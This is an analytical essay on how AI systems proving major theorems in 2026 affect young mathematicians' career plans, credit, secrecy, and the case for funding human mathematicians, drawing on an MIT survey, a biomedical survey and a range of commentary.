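A recovery in funding would be a particularly useful test of whether budgets or AI caused the cuts. If grants and foreign students return, universities that cut places for lack of money should restore them, as GW is doing. If universities had the money and the applicants but left doctoral places empty, mostly in the fields where AI can do the most, it would be much harder to blame the budget. Quinn reports one early sign of a recovery in foreign student numbers, a 9% rise in first-year international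 applicants through Common App, a shared application system for undergraduate degrees.

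## Are young researchers changing their plans because of AI?

Many young mathematicians say AI has made them less likely to stay in academic research, though few say they have decided to leave. The main evidence is a survey that three graduate students at MIT ran over three weeks in autumn 2026. AI is only one of the things that can discourage people from academic careers. Young biomedical scientists had turned away from them in early 2025, after cuts to American research funding and before AI had proved any major theorem. Mathematicians also fear that someone with an AI system will finish their work first, and some now keep unsolved problems to themselves.

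### A survey of 268 young mathematicians

Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff, doctoral students in MIT's mathematics department, meant to poll their classmates and write to the department about AI. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) ("Young mathematicians lose heart"), their questionnaire reached nearly 60 universities and drew 268 anonymous replies, which the three published on 29 October as *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. Huxiu's *《模型一代》一文爆火* (2026) ("'The Model Generation' goes viral") reports that about 85% of the respondents were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, and that they replied between 17 September and 8 October. Most respondents were in the United States.

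The table combines figures from *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*.

| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of continuing in academic mathematics | 70% say it has fallen | 9% say it has risen |
| Getting a permanent post | 76% expect it to be harder | 7% expect it to be easier |
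| Motivation to do research | 77% have less | 10% have more |
| Using AI in research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

In addition, 81% had considered changing their career or academic plans because of AI.

Press accounts disagree about what a figure of 76.5% measures. Huxiu reports it as the share who feel less motivated, which matches Romero's 77%. Radar Digital reports it as the share who would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on. On that question, Romero reports only that 86 people would be "very unhappy" and 6 "very happy". Huxiu's version has more support, though the two shares may have been similar.

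The 70% figure measures how many respondents thought they had become less likely to stay in academic math, but not how much less likely. They were asked whether "the probability of you continuing in academic math" had gone up or down over the previous couple of months. If the 70% had each lost 5 percentage points and nobody else had changed, the average chance of staying would have fallen by 3.5 points. If they had each lost 40, it would have fallen by 28.

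Radar Digital reports that far fewer people, 8%, had decided to change course, and that 56% were undecided. The 8% comes to about 20 people, whether it is a share of everyone or only of those who had considered a change. Some of them may be moving to another branch of mathematics, since the question covered academic plans as well as careers.

### Who answered, and when

People chose whether to answer the questionnaire, and those upset about AI had more reason to. If only 54% of young mathematicians had become less likely to stay, but they were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, they would make up 70% of the replies. A true share of 40% would produce the same result if they were three and a half times as likely to answer. American universities had about 15,000 doctoral students and postdocs in mathematics and statistics in 2024, so even if every respondent had been in the United States,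 fewer than one in fifty would have answered. Brandenberger and colleagues say that the sample does not represent the whole profession.

The survey's timing probably mattered too. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September. Two days later, Baker wrote that students and untenured researchers were, understandably, "freaking out". On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". It had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) on Proofs and Prompts, a blog where mathematicians discuss AI. On 5 October, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) described mathematicians' grief and anger. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts the next day, two days before the survey closed.

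Answers given in such a month may not last. Romero calls the survey a picture of a dying field, but accepts that feelings are changing by the week and that students may become more hopeful once things settle. They may equally have become gloomier, because the survey closed six weeks before Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. At an MIT panel in November, the mathematician Bryna Kra said that mathematics had changed more in two months than in the previous hundred years (Chu, 2026, *Following the "mathocalypse," mathematicians consider the future*).

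The mood was more mixed earlier in the year. At the July congress in Philadelphia, Understanding AI's reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians, from incoming graduate students to prominent professors, and was surprised that many were optimistic. They were different people, chosen in a different way, so the contrast doesn't prove that opinion shifted. But by late October Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a professor at the University of Connecticut, was urging colleagues with permanent posts to read an anonymous doctoral student's worries about the future, which he said many students share. His appeal appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *A Response to "Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?"* (2026), part of a series for people applying for doctoral places and postdocs that autumn.

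### What discourages them

Part of the discouragement is about money. Nearly 70% of respondents worried that funding for pure mathematics would move to private AI laboratories. One respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between a postdoc at $40,000 a year and $2,000 worth of AI use for a professor, DeepTech reports. That comparison leaves out the cost of paying someone else to teach any classes the postdoc would have taught.

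The expected departures would make permanent posts easier to get for those who stay, because most posts open when somebody retires or moves. If 100 candidates compete for 30 vacancies, the average candidate has a 30% chance, which would rise to about 45% if a third of them gave up. The 76% who expect permanent posts to become harder to get are therefore probably assuming that universities will open fewer posts, or that AI will make it harder for any one candidate to stand out. The people who leave may also be those with the best alternatives, who could include some of the strongest researchers.

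Some established mathematicians suggest that people could turn to "proof digestion", which means explaining the ideas in a proof that AI has found so that others can follow them. More than half of the respondents said they would rather leave than do only this kind of research. They doubted that any funder would pay large numbers of young people to do it, and expected AI to take it over as well. The question was about an extreme case in which people had nothing else left to do, so the answers don't show how many would object to digesting proofs some of the time.

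Their reasons for choosing mathematics make the answer more puzzling. They most often named understanding an area deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, with solving problems third. Digesting a proof can lead to deep understanding, but respondents seem to think that understanding comes from searching for the proof themselves. One compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain tops, where every plank is sound but someone who has never climbed through the valley can't tell why the bridge has to be there.

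Many use AI anyway. Of those who described how they use it, 85% searched the literature with it, 68% looked for mistakes, 54% proved particular results and 13% produced whole proofs. More than 60% paid for a subscription themselves, and about 17%, or some 45 people, spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. As recently as March, *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) had advised readers not to pay that much and to ask someone with access to run their questions. DeepTech attributes the spending mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

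Supervision has changed for some of them too. Respondents described taking a problem to a supervisor and being told to ask AI, and professors emailing them AI proofs to check. These are individual complaints, and nobody has counted how common this is, but they describe students losing the conversations through which mathematicians learn their trade. More than half of respondents thought their departments had responded badly to AI.

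Established researchers have less to lose from AI than students do. Huxiu cites Charles Fefferman, a 77-year-old mathematician who expects AI to let experienced people explore bolder ideas, because testing an idea that will probably fail now takes little effort. Fefferman has long had a secure position and the judgement to choose such ideas. Students still have to develop that judgement and win a position, and they need results of their own to do either.

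### Biomedical scientists after the funding cuts

Azoulay and colleagues asked young biomedical scientists about their plans in March 2025, a few weeks into the Trump administration's changes to research funding. Barely half of the 916 respondents said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from what they reported for six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points, and the share satisfied with having done a doctorate fell by 16.

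This sample is better than the mathematicians'. Azoulay and colleagues had a list of 13,240 doctoral students and postdocs in 2,466 laboratories, which they had compiled for a study of laboratory management unrelated to the cuts. Fewer than one in ten answered, but the list let the researchers compare respondents with nonrespondents. The two groups were similar in career stage and in the share with foreign degrees, although a larger share of the respondents were women. Brandenberger and colleagues had no list that would let them make such a comparison.

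Both surveys rely on memory. People who are unhappy now may remember having been happier than they were, which would exaggerate the fall. Azoulay and colleagues could check this for 262 respondents who had rated their satisfaction with the doctorate in phone interviews before the end of 2024. The check doesn't cover the question about staying in academia.

The mathematicians' 70% is the share who moved in one direction by any amount, whereas the biomedical scientists' 22 points is the drop in the share who called themselves likely to stay. Suppose 74 of 100 people were likely to stay, and 70 of the 100 then became less sure. If 22 of those 70 dropped below "likely", the share would fall to 52%, as it did among the biomedical scientists. The mathematicians' answers are therefore compatible with a drop of about 22 points, or a much smaller or larger one.

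The biomedical results show that young scientists' plans can change within weeks for reasons unrelated to AI. American mathematicians face the funding cuts too, and these may explain some of their pessimism about permanent posts. But Brandenberger and colleagues asked about changes since the summer of 2026, more than a year after the cuts began, and most of the news in those months was about AI. AI is therefore the more likely reason for the recent change.

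Azoulay and colleagues stress that they measured intentions, which usually shift before anyone leaves. Total doctoral enrolment in science, engineering and health at American universities reached a record in autumn 2025, so students didn't abandon their degrees in large numbers in the six months after the survey. This is weak reassurance, because a student who gives up on academia will often finish her doctorate first, and her decision will only show when she doesn't apply for a postdoc. Azoulay and colleagues argue that by the time departures appear in workforce statistics, there will be much less chance to change the policy that caused them.

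### Early-career researchers in other fields

The longest-running study of young researchers' attitudes is Harbingers, a project led by the CIBER Research Centre in Britain, which has followed people in more than a dozen countries for a decade. Its interviewers ask each person dozens of open-ended questions. In the 2024 round, a large majority expected scholarly communication to be transformed and agreed that AI would shape the change, but they disagreed about what form it would take. The interviewers concluded that the future looked good for journals but less so for most early-career researchers.

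The 2025 round included direct questions about careers. *Do early career researchers consider AI as an opportunity or a threat?* (2026) draws on interviews with more than 60 people in six countries and many subjects. The project chose them for convenience, not as a representative sample, so the interviews are better for learning why people worry than how many do. Science in Poland's *Young researchers use AI but remain wary, study finds* reports that participants used AI to check spelling, translate, summarise, prepare presentations and search databases, and were cautious about its reliability.

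The difference from the mathematicians is striking, but it may reflect the year as much as the field, because the interviews took place before AI's major proofs of 2026. A biologist who uses AI to polish her English has little reason to think it will replace her, and many mathematicians could have said the same in early 2025. A fair comparison would require asking mathematicians, biologists and historians the same questions in the same month, and nobody has done that.

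Young people in general may also have become more worried about AI and work. Huxiu compares two surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In 2025, older people in 25 countries were more concerned about AI than younger people. In 2026, across 37 countries, people aged 18 to 34 were much more worried than older people about jobs. The surveys covered different countries and may have used different questions, so they don't establish a trend. But some of what the mathematicians reported may be common to their generation rather than specific to mathematics.

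### The sphere-packing project

A company has already finished a project that a group of mathematicians started. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which arrangement of equal spheres fills eight-dimensional space most densely, which helped win her a Fields Medal. In 2024, after meeting her in Lausanne, Sidharth Hariharan, now a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, began leading work to write the proof in Lean. His team first broke the proof into small steps in a blueprint, then translated the steps one by one.

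In Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of a step she hasn't proved yet. In autumn 2025, a start-up called Math, Inc. told the team that its AI system, Gauss, had filled in 30 of these gaps, including an integral the team had struggled with for months. The team was amazed, according to the project's account on the Lean community website. The company sent some of Gauss's contributions and then stopped writing, and the team didn't learn why for more than two months. In February 2026, Gauss finished the eight-dimensional proof in five days, according to EPFL.

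The five days cover only the last stretch, because Gauss started from a blueprint and proved steps that had taken people about two years. The next result, the 24-dimensional proof, needed less human work. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that the company gave Gauss only Viazovska's paper, and the system turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean. The two proofs use related methods, which probably helped.

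Hariharan's team had planned to make part of the work an undergraduate's thesis. He told Scientific American, "that's how it is, I guess. AI is disruptive." Poiroux said that Math, Inc. had been excited and had not fully considered the consequences. He said it might have looked as if the company had deliberately kept its progress secret, and that it would be more careful in future. The company now works with Hariharan and other experts.

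Formal proof projects are unusually vulnerable to this. The team had chosen a theorem already known to be true, published a plan for proving it, and broken the plan into pieces a computer could check. This approach helps bring students into a project, since a newcomer can take on one small step, but it also suits an AI system very well.

The machine's proof still left work for people. Math, Inc. (2026) puts the whole effort at about 200,000 lines in three weeks, or roughly 9,500 lines a day. Mathlib has grown to about two million lines since 2017 with more than 600 contributors, an average of about 600 lines a day, but its contributors write for other people to reuse. In an August talk, *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (2026), Hariharan described "canonising" the sphere-packing proof, which presumably means turning a correct proof into one that others can build on. Carnegie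 Mellon University's *AI Claimed to Verify a Proof; A Ph.D. Student Says Work Remains* (2026) made a similar point in September. The project continued after the company finished, but its leader's task changed from proving the steps to cleaning up the system's proofs. Many of the young mathematicians in the MIT survey said they didn't want a career of that kind of work.

### Who gets the credit

Mathematicians give most of the credit for a theorem to whoever proves it first. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) calls this an "ownership culture" centred on priority and publication records. This culture can discourage useful work even without AI. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis recalls announcing what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, after he had quit academia and founded a machine-learning start-up. He hoped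 a younger mathematician would write out the proof. He came to think that nobody had a reason to, because he had already claimed the result.

AI companies now make such claims on a much larger scale. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but concluded in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that the human work it rests on had not received proper credit. An earlier OpenAI announcement had already caused heated disagreement, as the title of Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem* suggests.

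Famous mathematicians can make complaints about missing credit heard. A postdoc whose paper supplied one useful idea to an AI proof may not even find out, because a system that has learned from thousands of papers doesn't necessarily cite the ones it used. The hiring committee reading her record would then see fewer citations than her work had earned. The experts criticized missing credit in a proof important enough for five of them to examine, but hundreds of less important manuscripts are unlikely to be examined as closely.

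### Hiding unfinished work

Researchers have always risked being beaten to a result, but a rival used to need months of work and the right training. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) concludes that "an open problem list is a bullseye painted on your field," because a rival now only has to pick a problem that a respected mathematician liked enough to publicise, paste it into an AI system with a few words of encouragement, and wait an hour or two.

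An invented example shows why this makes people secretive. Suppose a student working quietly needs twelve months to solve a problem, and each month there is a 1% chance that somebody else solves it. She has an 89% chance of solving it first. If she talks about it openly, colleagues' ideas cut the time to six months, but wider interest raises the monthly risk to 1.5%. Her chance is then 91%, so talking is slightly better. But if anyone who hears about the problem can give it to an AI system, the monthly risk might rise to 10%, and talking would cut her chance to 53%. Using AI herself to finish in a month would bring it back to 90%, which may be why so many people who dislike AI tools pay for them.

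Some respondents to Brandenberger and colleagues' survey said they no longer discuss current work on social media or at conferences, leave future directions out of their papers, and are careful even in casual conversation. One research group showed a visitor a problem they had been stuck on for months, and they agreed to work on it together without AI. A few days later he emailed them a complete AI proof. Another respondent said that this year's AI announcements had made several papers his collaborators were writing not worth publishing.

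The survey shows that some people are holding back their open questions, but it doesn't measure how many. If many people stopped publishing them, supervisors would lose one of their main sources of beginner problems. Researchers could find out how common this is by counting the open questions in papers from before and after 2026.

Students also can't tell which problems are safe from AI. Tao (2026) points out that there is no clear boundary between problems AI can and can't solve, partly because the technology is changing so fast and partly because AI companies don't disclose their failures. A student choosing a thesis topic to work on for several years would gain a lot from a list of problems on which a company's best system had spent a week without making progress.

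AI can also push people to publish too early. DeepTech reports that an Italian mathematician who had worked alone on the Riemann hypothesis for nearly twelve years rushed out an unfinished manuscript around the time of Alpöge's announcement. Other mathematicians could have judged a finished manuscript more easily.

András Juhász, an Oxford professor who says he fears for his own profession, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but shouldn't keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Everyone in the field can use a theorem once someone proves it, with or without AI, but the student who was working on the problem loses the most.

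Researchers who use AI to solve a problem first can choose to share the credit more fairly with others working on it. In Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, a mathematician describes how he and his collaborators were working on a problem about the Monster group, a very large and well-known algebraic structure, when they learned that someone named Aluna had already solved it. An OpenAI model had generated a method that would have taken the team months to develop, and the computation ran for 43 hours on a supercomputing cluster. Aluna invited the team to write a joint paper with him instead of publishing alone, though he had no obligation to do so.

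## Why would a society keep paying human mathematicians and scientists?

Funders who want only correct theorems have less and less reason to employ mathematicians. Mathematicians have a stronger case for funding from universities that need teachers, governments that want their citizens to understand mathematics, and anyone who needs a person able to judge an AI system's work. These funders could sustain mathematics as a profession, though probably a smaller one than today's.

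According to Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI Crisis*, a guide for graduate students, if truth is all that matters, a society should divide its mathematics budget among people and machines according to how well each produces truths. People already do badly by that rule. Chu (2026), in *Mathematicians need to act*, reports that the ten results OpenAI released in August cost roughly $2,000 in computing, less than a postdoc on $40,000 a year earns in a month. Famous problems cost far more. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, estimates that OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing for its Navier–Stokes proof. That would pay 375 such postdocs for a year, but nobody could have counted on them to solve the problem.

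### Are people still needed to prove theorems?

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote a week after the Navier–Stokes announcement that he never expects to prove another theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it", though he may still prove some for his own or other people's enjoyment or edification.

A month earlier, Schneier and Rafi (2026) had argued in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. They sorted AI's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture was both, since its counterexample used ideas from algebraic number theory. They had not yet seen an AI system build a substantial new theory to solve a problem.

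Their general comparison lasted only a few weeks. They had listed Claude's unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis among the results that illustrated AI's limits, and Alpöge announced the proof about three months later. In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society wrote that leading models had gone in three months from about the level of a strong student to solving several open questions, according to Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*

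The two categories were also less limiting than they sounded. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, points out that disproving the unit distance conjecture took infinitely many counterexamples, which is close to proving a general statement. He suspects that 99% of theorems use known mathematics. If so, most human mathematicians would also fail a test that demanded a new theory. In May, Gasarch had suggested that the unit distance result might be a rare event, but he admits that this suggestion has not held up well.

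The claim about new theories has held up better. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson reports that his wife, Moshkovitz, told him the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture "invents a completely new bizarre code". The code is a new object, but it is unclear whether it will develop into a theory. Andreas Thom, whose earlier work led to one of OpenAI's August results, said in The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* that the new concepts emerged only when people engaged with the AI's proof. Nobody has fully understood the Riemann proof, so mathematicians can't yet say whether it contains ideas they would call a theory.

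Schneier and Rafi expected AI to become capable of this kind of creativity too, and guessed this would happen "sooner rather than later". A university that appoints a 35-year-old to a permanent post may pay her for thirty years, so it needs a reason to employ her that will outlast the current models.

In a 2014 book quoted by Understanding AI, Jordan Ellenberg observed that computers had taken over many calculations once counted as research, and that mathematicians had moved on to other problems. But he made an exception for machines that completely surpass people's mental powers. Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields medallist who joined OpenAI, expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" at research-level mathematics. Chu expects AI to become better than people at proving theorems, perhaps within two to five years. One of her reasons is that everyone who wants to work on certain geometric spaces has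 to spend years learning a large body of algebra, and eventually dies, whereas a model has to learn it only once. That advantage would remain even if AI never became cleverer than the best mathematicians.

Some mathematicians therefore think the human role is to decide what to prove. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, a guest post on Aaronson's blog, urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen. Wick, in *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, published by Washington University in St. Louis, says judging which problems matter will be the last skill AI takes over. His example is David Hilbert's list of 23 problems from 1900, which shaped whole areas of research for decades.

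Borretti, in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, replies that AI will exceed people in taste as well. At some point, he argues, a person who chooses the direction will get worse results than one who gives the system a proof checker and leaves it alone. Whether he is right depends on how the results are judged. AI may well choose better for an engineer who wants the most useful theorems. But if the aim is to satisfy people's curiosity, the results have to be judged partly by what people find interesting, however capable the AI is. Even so, choosing problems doesn't employ many people; Hilbert, for example, drew up his list alone.

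### The four functions of mathematics

Etingof and Gerovitch, who teach at MIT, make the broadest case for keeping mathematicians. They argue that mathematics has four functions that all still need people: discovering fundamental truths, forming part of human culture, providing tools for applications, and developing people's minds.

Their case for the first function begins with the need to formulate and rank questions. They concede that AI may eventually do this better too, but argue that the purpose of finding truths is to expand human knowledge, so a proof that nobody understands is unfinished work. Bryna Kra similarly told The Washington Post that a proof nobody understands doesn't become part of the literature. Yet mathematicians can use a computer-checked theorem without understanding its proof. If the Riemann hypothesis were established by a proof nobody understood, many would want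 to use it immediately, but Kra's rule would keep it out of the literature.

Etingof and Gerovitch say that mathematics as culture will still need mathematicians to interpret and communicate it, even if they discover less. They expect mathematics as a tool to need people because AI creates more opportunities to apply it, especially in AI safety. They also expect students to still want human teachers because people are social. Of these three roles, the cultural one most clearly requires people, but it is also the hardest to earn a salary from. Companies pay well for useful mathematics, but they have little reason to care whether a person produced it.

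Aougab goes further and says that mathematics is by definition a human practice, like dancing or speaking, and that it dies when no people are doing it. On this definition, machines could never do all the mathematics. But the definition requires only that somebody does mathematics, perhaps unpaid in the evenings. Aougab himself warns of a future in which hardly anyone could pursue mathematics professionally, though he says the death of the career might not be so bad if something like a universal basic income gave people time to think and write. He wants to preserve that time, and the profession is a means to it.

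Many mathematicians say they do their work because they enjoy it, which explains why people want the job but doesn't give anyone else a reason to pay for it. Pierre Deligne, one of the most honoured mathematicians alive, chose the career when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing", according to an essay in the Boston Review.

Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, said on Quanta Magazine's panel *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) that he met people in graduate school who were much better at mathematics than he was, and was happy to spend his life on the subject anyway. He expects people to feel the same about AI. They may, but universities had good reason to employ others alongside the people who outshone Venkatesh, because those people could each work on only a few problems at a time, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of its best model.

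### Teaching pays for most of the posts

Wick argues that most mathematics departments justify their size by teaching undergraduates, including calculus for engineers, statistics for future doctors and linear algebra for business students. He thinks AI tutoring threatens the average mathematician's job more than AI proofs do. He gives no figures, and some of his claims about AI's limits are already out of date. But his argument fits the pause in admissions at George Washington University, where leaders worried about undergraduate numbers.

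Teaching income can support research only while universities let professors spend part of their time on it. Suppose a department has to staff 150 classes a year. If each professor teaches three, which leaves time for research, the department needs 50 professors. It would need only 25 if AI tutoring persuaded the university to offer half as many classes. It would also need only 25 if the university kept every class but asked each professor to teach six, because it no longer thought their research worth paying for. So AI that proves theorems could eliminate mathematicians' jobs even if students still wanted human teachers.

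Etingof and Gerovitch are more confident about teaching. They note that students have had excellent online texts and lectures for years, yet universities still teach in person, because institutions don't just choose the cheapest way to deliver information. But AI tutors can answer students' questions, which the older online lectures couldn't do. In the Harvard physics trial, students learned more from a carefully prepared AI tutor than from a good class, although the trial covered only two topics.

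Demand for mathematical training probably doesn't depend on anyone needing the answers students produce. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the same Quanta panel that a student who gives her homework to AI is like someone who lifts weights at the gym with a forklift. People still go to gyms even though machines do the heavy lifting, and they pay for trainers, but a good trainer needn't hold a weightlifting record. A university could likewise meet the demand for mathematical training with full-time lecturers who do no research, and American departments were already moving in that direction before AI could prove theorems.

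Society might keep paying mathematicians to teach, which Barak would say has long been one of their main jobs. In *Math after AI*, he expects education to matter as much as ever, because people will need to be well educated to keep control of their future as AI grows more powerful. He may be right, but this is at least as strong a reason to pay school teachers as to pay research mathematicians.

Etingof and Gerovitch note that donors' endowments pay for a noticeable share of mathematics posts, and that universities generally can't spend this money on anything else. This makes endowed posts safer than others, but they tend to go to established professors, so they would protect senior mathematicians for longer than people trying to enter the profession.

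### Paying for applications

Companies and government departments pay for mathematics because it solves their problems. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) thinks the real danger is that they will take those problems to AI instead. If scientists and businesses stop relying on mathematics to understand what they are doing, he argues, the subject will lose much of its legitimacy. He wants mathematicians to develop new ways of using AI themselves, including methods other than language models. Many young mathematicians who tried this have left for technology companies, because their computer science papers did not count when they applied for mathematics jobs. Industry may therefore keep paying mathematicians, but many of them will work outside universities and some will stop training students.

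Barak makes the traditional case for research with no application in view. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. People now use number theory to encrypt messages and relativity to correct satellite navigation. But these examples support paying for curiosity-driven mathematics whether humans or AI do it. If AI can explore number theory for its own sake, a funder could get the unexpected benefits without paying mathematicians.

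Barak anticipates this and argues that useful applications can take decades to appear, so even if "artificial scholarly communities" produced equally valuable work, nobody could verify it soon, and removing people in the meantime would be unwise. This is a good argument for moving slowly, but it weakens as evidence accumulates, so it would protect today's students better than it would protect later generations.

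Etingof and Gerovitch also argue that mathematicians are a form of insurance, like a fire department that a town maintains even though there is no fire on most days. Nobody can predict which expertise society will need, it takes years to acquire, and people lose it if they stop practising at the frontier.

The comparison with a fire department is a good one, but it doesn't settle how many mathematicians a country should pay. A town can use its record of fires to decide how large a department it needs, while a country has to estimate how often it will need mathematicians. Suppose that 1,000 research mathematicians cost $200,000 each a year, or $2 billion in total over a decade, and that in any decade there is a 5% chance of an emergency in which they can do something AI can't. They are worth the money if they would prevent a loss of more than $40 billion in that emergency. A serious flaw in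 the encryption behind bank payments might cost that much. But perhaps 200 mathematicians could deal with it just as well, in which case the argument doesn't justify paying 1,000. The argument also fails if AI is likely to be better than people in every emergency that matters.

### Paying for understanding

Governments and charities are the funders who could most easily decide to pay people to understand mathematics and leave the proofs to machines. Chu thinks mathematicians have to persuade them to do so, because people will lose any direct competition with AI. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the purpose of universities was always to produce sound knowledge in the service of human understanding, not to accumulate results. He follows William Thurston, a Fields medallist who argued that mathematicians should be judged by how far they advance human understanding.

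Universities have long rewarded results. Bessis complained in April that mathematicians made their careers by proving hard theorems and got little credit for writing clear accounts or inventing good definitions. After the Riemann proof, he wrote in *Beyond the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) that something huge had ended for mathematicians, though he doesn't think their subject is finished. Funders who have heard for decades that theorems show a grant was worthwhile may reasonably ask why they no longer do.

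Venkatesh told the panel that mathematics is both a science and a humanity, and that mathematicians have stressed the science, at least since the Second World War, because it brings in more money. He would like them to embrace the humanistic side. The idea is attractive, but his own account implies that it would bring in less money. Universities have treated the humanities less generously than the sciences, and Boston University suspended admissions to several humanities doctorates in 2024, before AI had proved any major theorem. If governments funded mathematicians as they fund historians, there would still be mathematicians, but probably fewer.

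Public money for pure research is also fairly recent. It began with the royal academies and research universities that appeared from the seventeenth century onwards. Barak recalls that Archimedes advised a king, the Medici family supported Galileo, Fermat was a lawyer and Newton worked at the Royal Mint. He is hopeful because funding has changed before and can change again. The earlier arrangements supported remarkable people, but only a handful, and most had to be rich, well connected or employed at something else.

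Chu defends mathematicians who choose to work without AI, drawing on an argument from her friend Marcel Goh, a doctoral student at McGill University. Goh argues that a doctor would be wrong to refuse a tool that lets her diagnose more patients more accurately, but an office worker or a digital artist might not be wrong to refuse one. Chu puts most pure mathematicians with the office worker and the artist, because their work directly affects only other mathematicians. This is a fair reason to let them work slowly, but it could make it harder to persuade a government to pay them.

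Outsiders may also suspect that mathematicians are defending their own position. *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (Loh, 2026) reports that the economist Joshua Gans called their protests a reaction to "a loss of control from incumbents in a scientific field". Mathematicians can have a stake in the conclusion and still be right, and they understand best what would be lost. But their case is stronger if their reasons would also persuade people who don't enjoy mathematics.

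Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, thinks some funders aren't considering these reasons. He told the panel that people are using AI as a "Trojan horse for anti-intellectualism", to justify cuts to graduate funding and science that they wanted anyway. If he is right, showing that AI can't do a mathematician's job would not restore the funding.

### People to check and direct AI

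Loh, a mathematician writing on Terence Tao's blog, thinks that AI will create more work for human experts than there are people to do it. He assumes that humans should help humanity flourish. He argues that no species has ever handed control of its future to a much less capable one, so people must keep control of AI while they can. Older software followed instructions that somebody had written, but nobody can read a modern AI system's reasoning from its artificial neurons. He concludes that an expert must be in charge wherever AI controls something important, from banking to drinking water.

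There are far more points that need an expert than there are experts, so Loh expects a "tsunami" of skilled jobs. He predicts that points without an expert will fail, and that AI companies will either slow down to match the supply of people or be forced to by disasters. He includes mathematics because somebody committed to humanity has to steer its research, and such people need a community to train them. He accepts that without the axiom, "humans are optional".

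His observation about species is a problem for his own solution. If a less capable species can't control a much more capable one, a human expert may not be able to control a much more capable AI either. He could answer that this is why AI has to slow down, but then the jobs depend on somebody slowing it. They also depend on somebody paying for them. A firm may leave a control point without an expert, or put another AI system there, if other people would bear most of the cost of an accident. Regulations or liability law could change that, as they do for airline pilots.

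The argument is weakest in pure mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, but a few experts can do that for a whole field. Explaining the proofs would take more people. If each of OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts took a mathematician two months to understand and write up, the whole release would take about 120 years of work. At $150,000 a year, that would cost $18 million, a little more than Aaronson's estimate of the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI could easily afford it, but it would employ only 120 people for a year, in a country with about 15,000 doctoral students and postdocs in mathematics and statistics. AI companies would have to publish such releases constantly to employ a large part of the profession this way, and AI may soon explain its own proofs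 better than it does now.

Checking would employ more mathematicians if it included work on AI itself or on the systems it runs. Etingof and Gerovitch name AI safety as a promising field, and Tsimerman has chosen it. Chu objects that AI companies have discouraged talented people from mathematics and will hire them to solve problems the companies are creating. She may be right about the companies' motives, but the work could still be necessary. It would not by itself support people who study number theory, unless safety researchers need skills that come from years of work on such problems. Koberda's point that people need years of training to find subtle errors suggests that they need some skills of this kind. In that case, anyone who wants reliable checkers in 2045 has to pay to train students now, and an AI company has little reason to pay for students who may later join a rival.

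### Chess, portraits and human computers

Optimists about mathematics often point to chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but Barak says chess is thriving. Chu quotes a doctoral student who consoled himself that photography still exists although it wiped out much of the trade in painted portraits. Chu was not consoled, and points out how artists and photographers are paid. Neither Barak nor Chu gives figures for how many people earn a living in these occupations. The comparison depends heavily on those figures and on what customers were paying for.

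| Occupation | Who paid | What they wanted | What machines did to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess professionals | Sponsors, spectators and pupils | To watch people compete, or to learn | Players train with computers, and people still pay to watch people |
| Portrait painters | The people in the portraits | Mostly a likeness | Photographers supplied it more cheaply, and painters kept a smaller luxury trade |
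| Human computers | Armies, observatories and aircraft laboratories | Correct numbers | Electronic computers took over, and the occupation disappeared |

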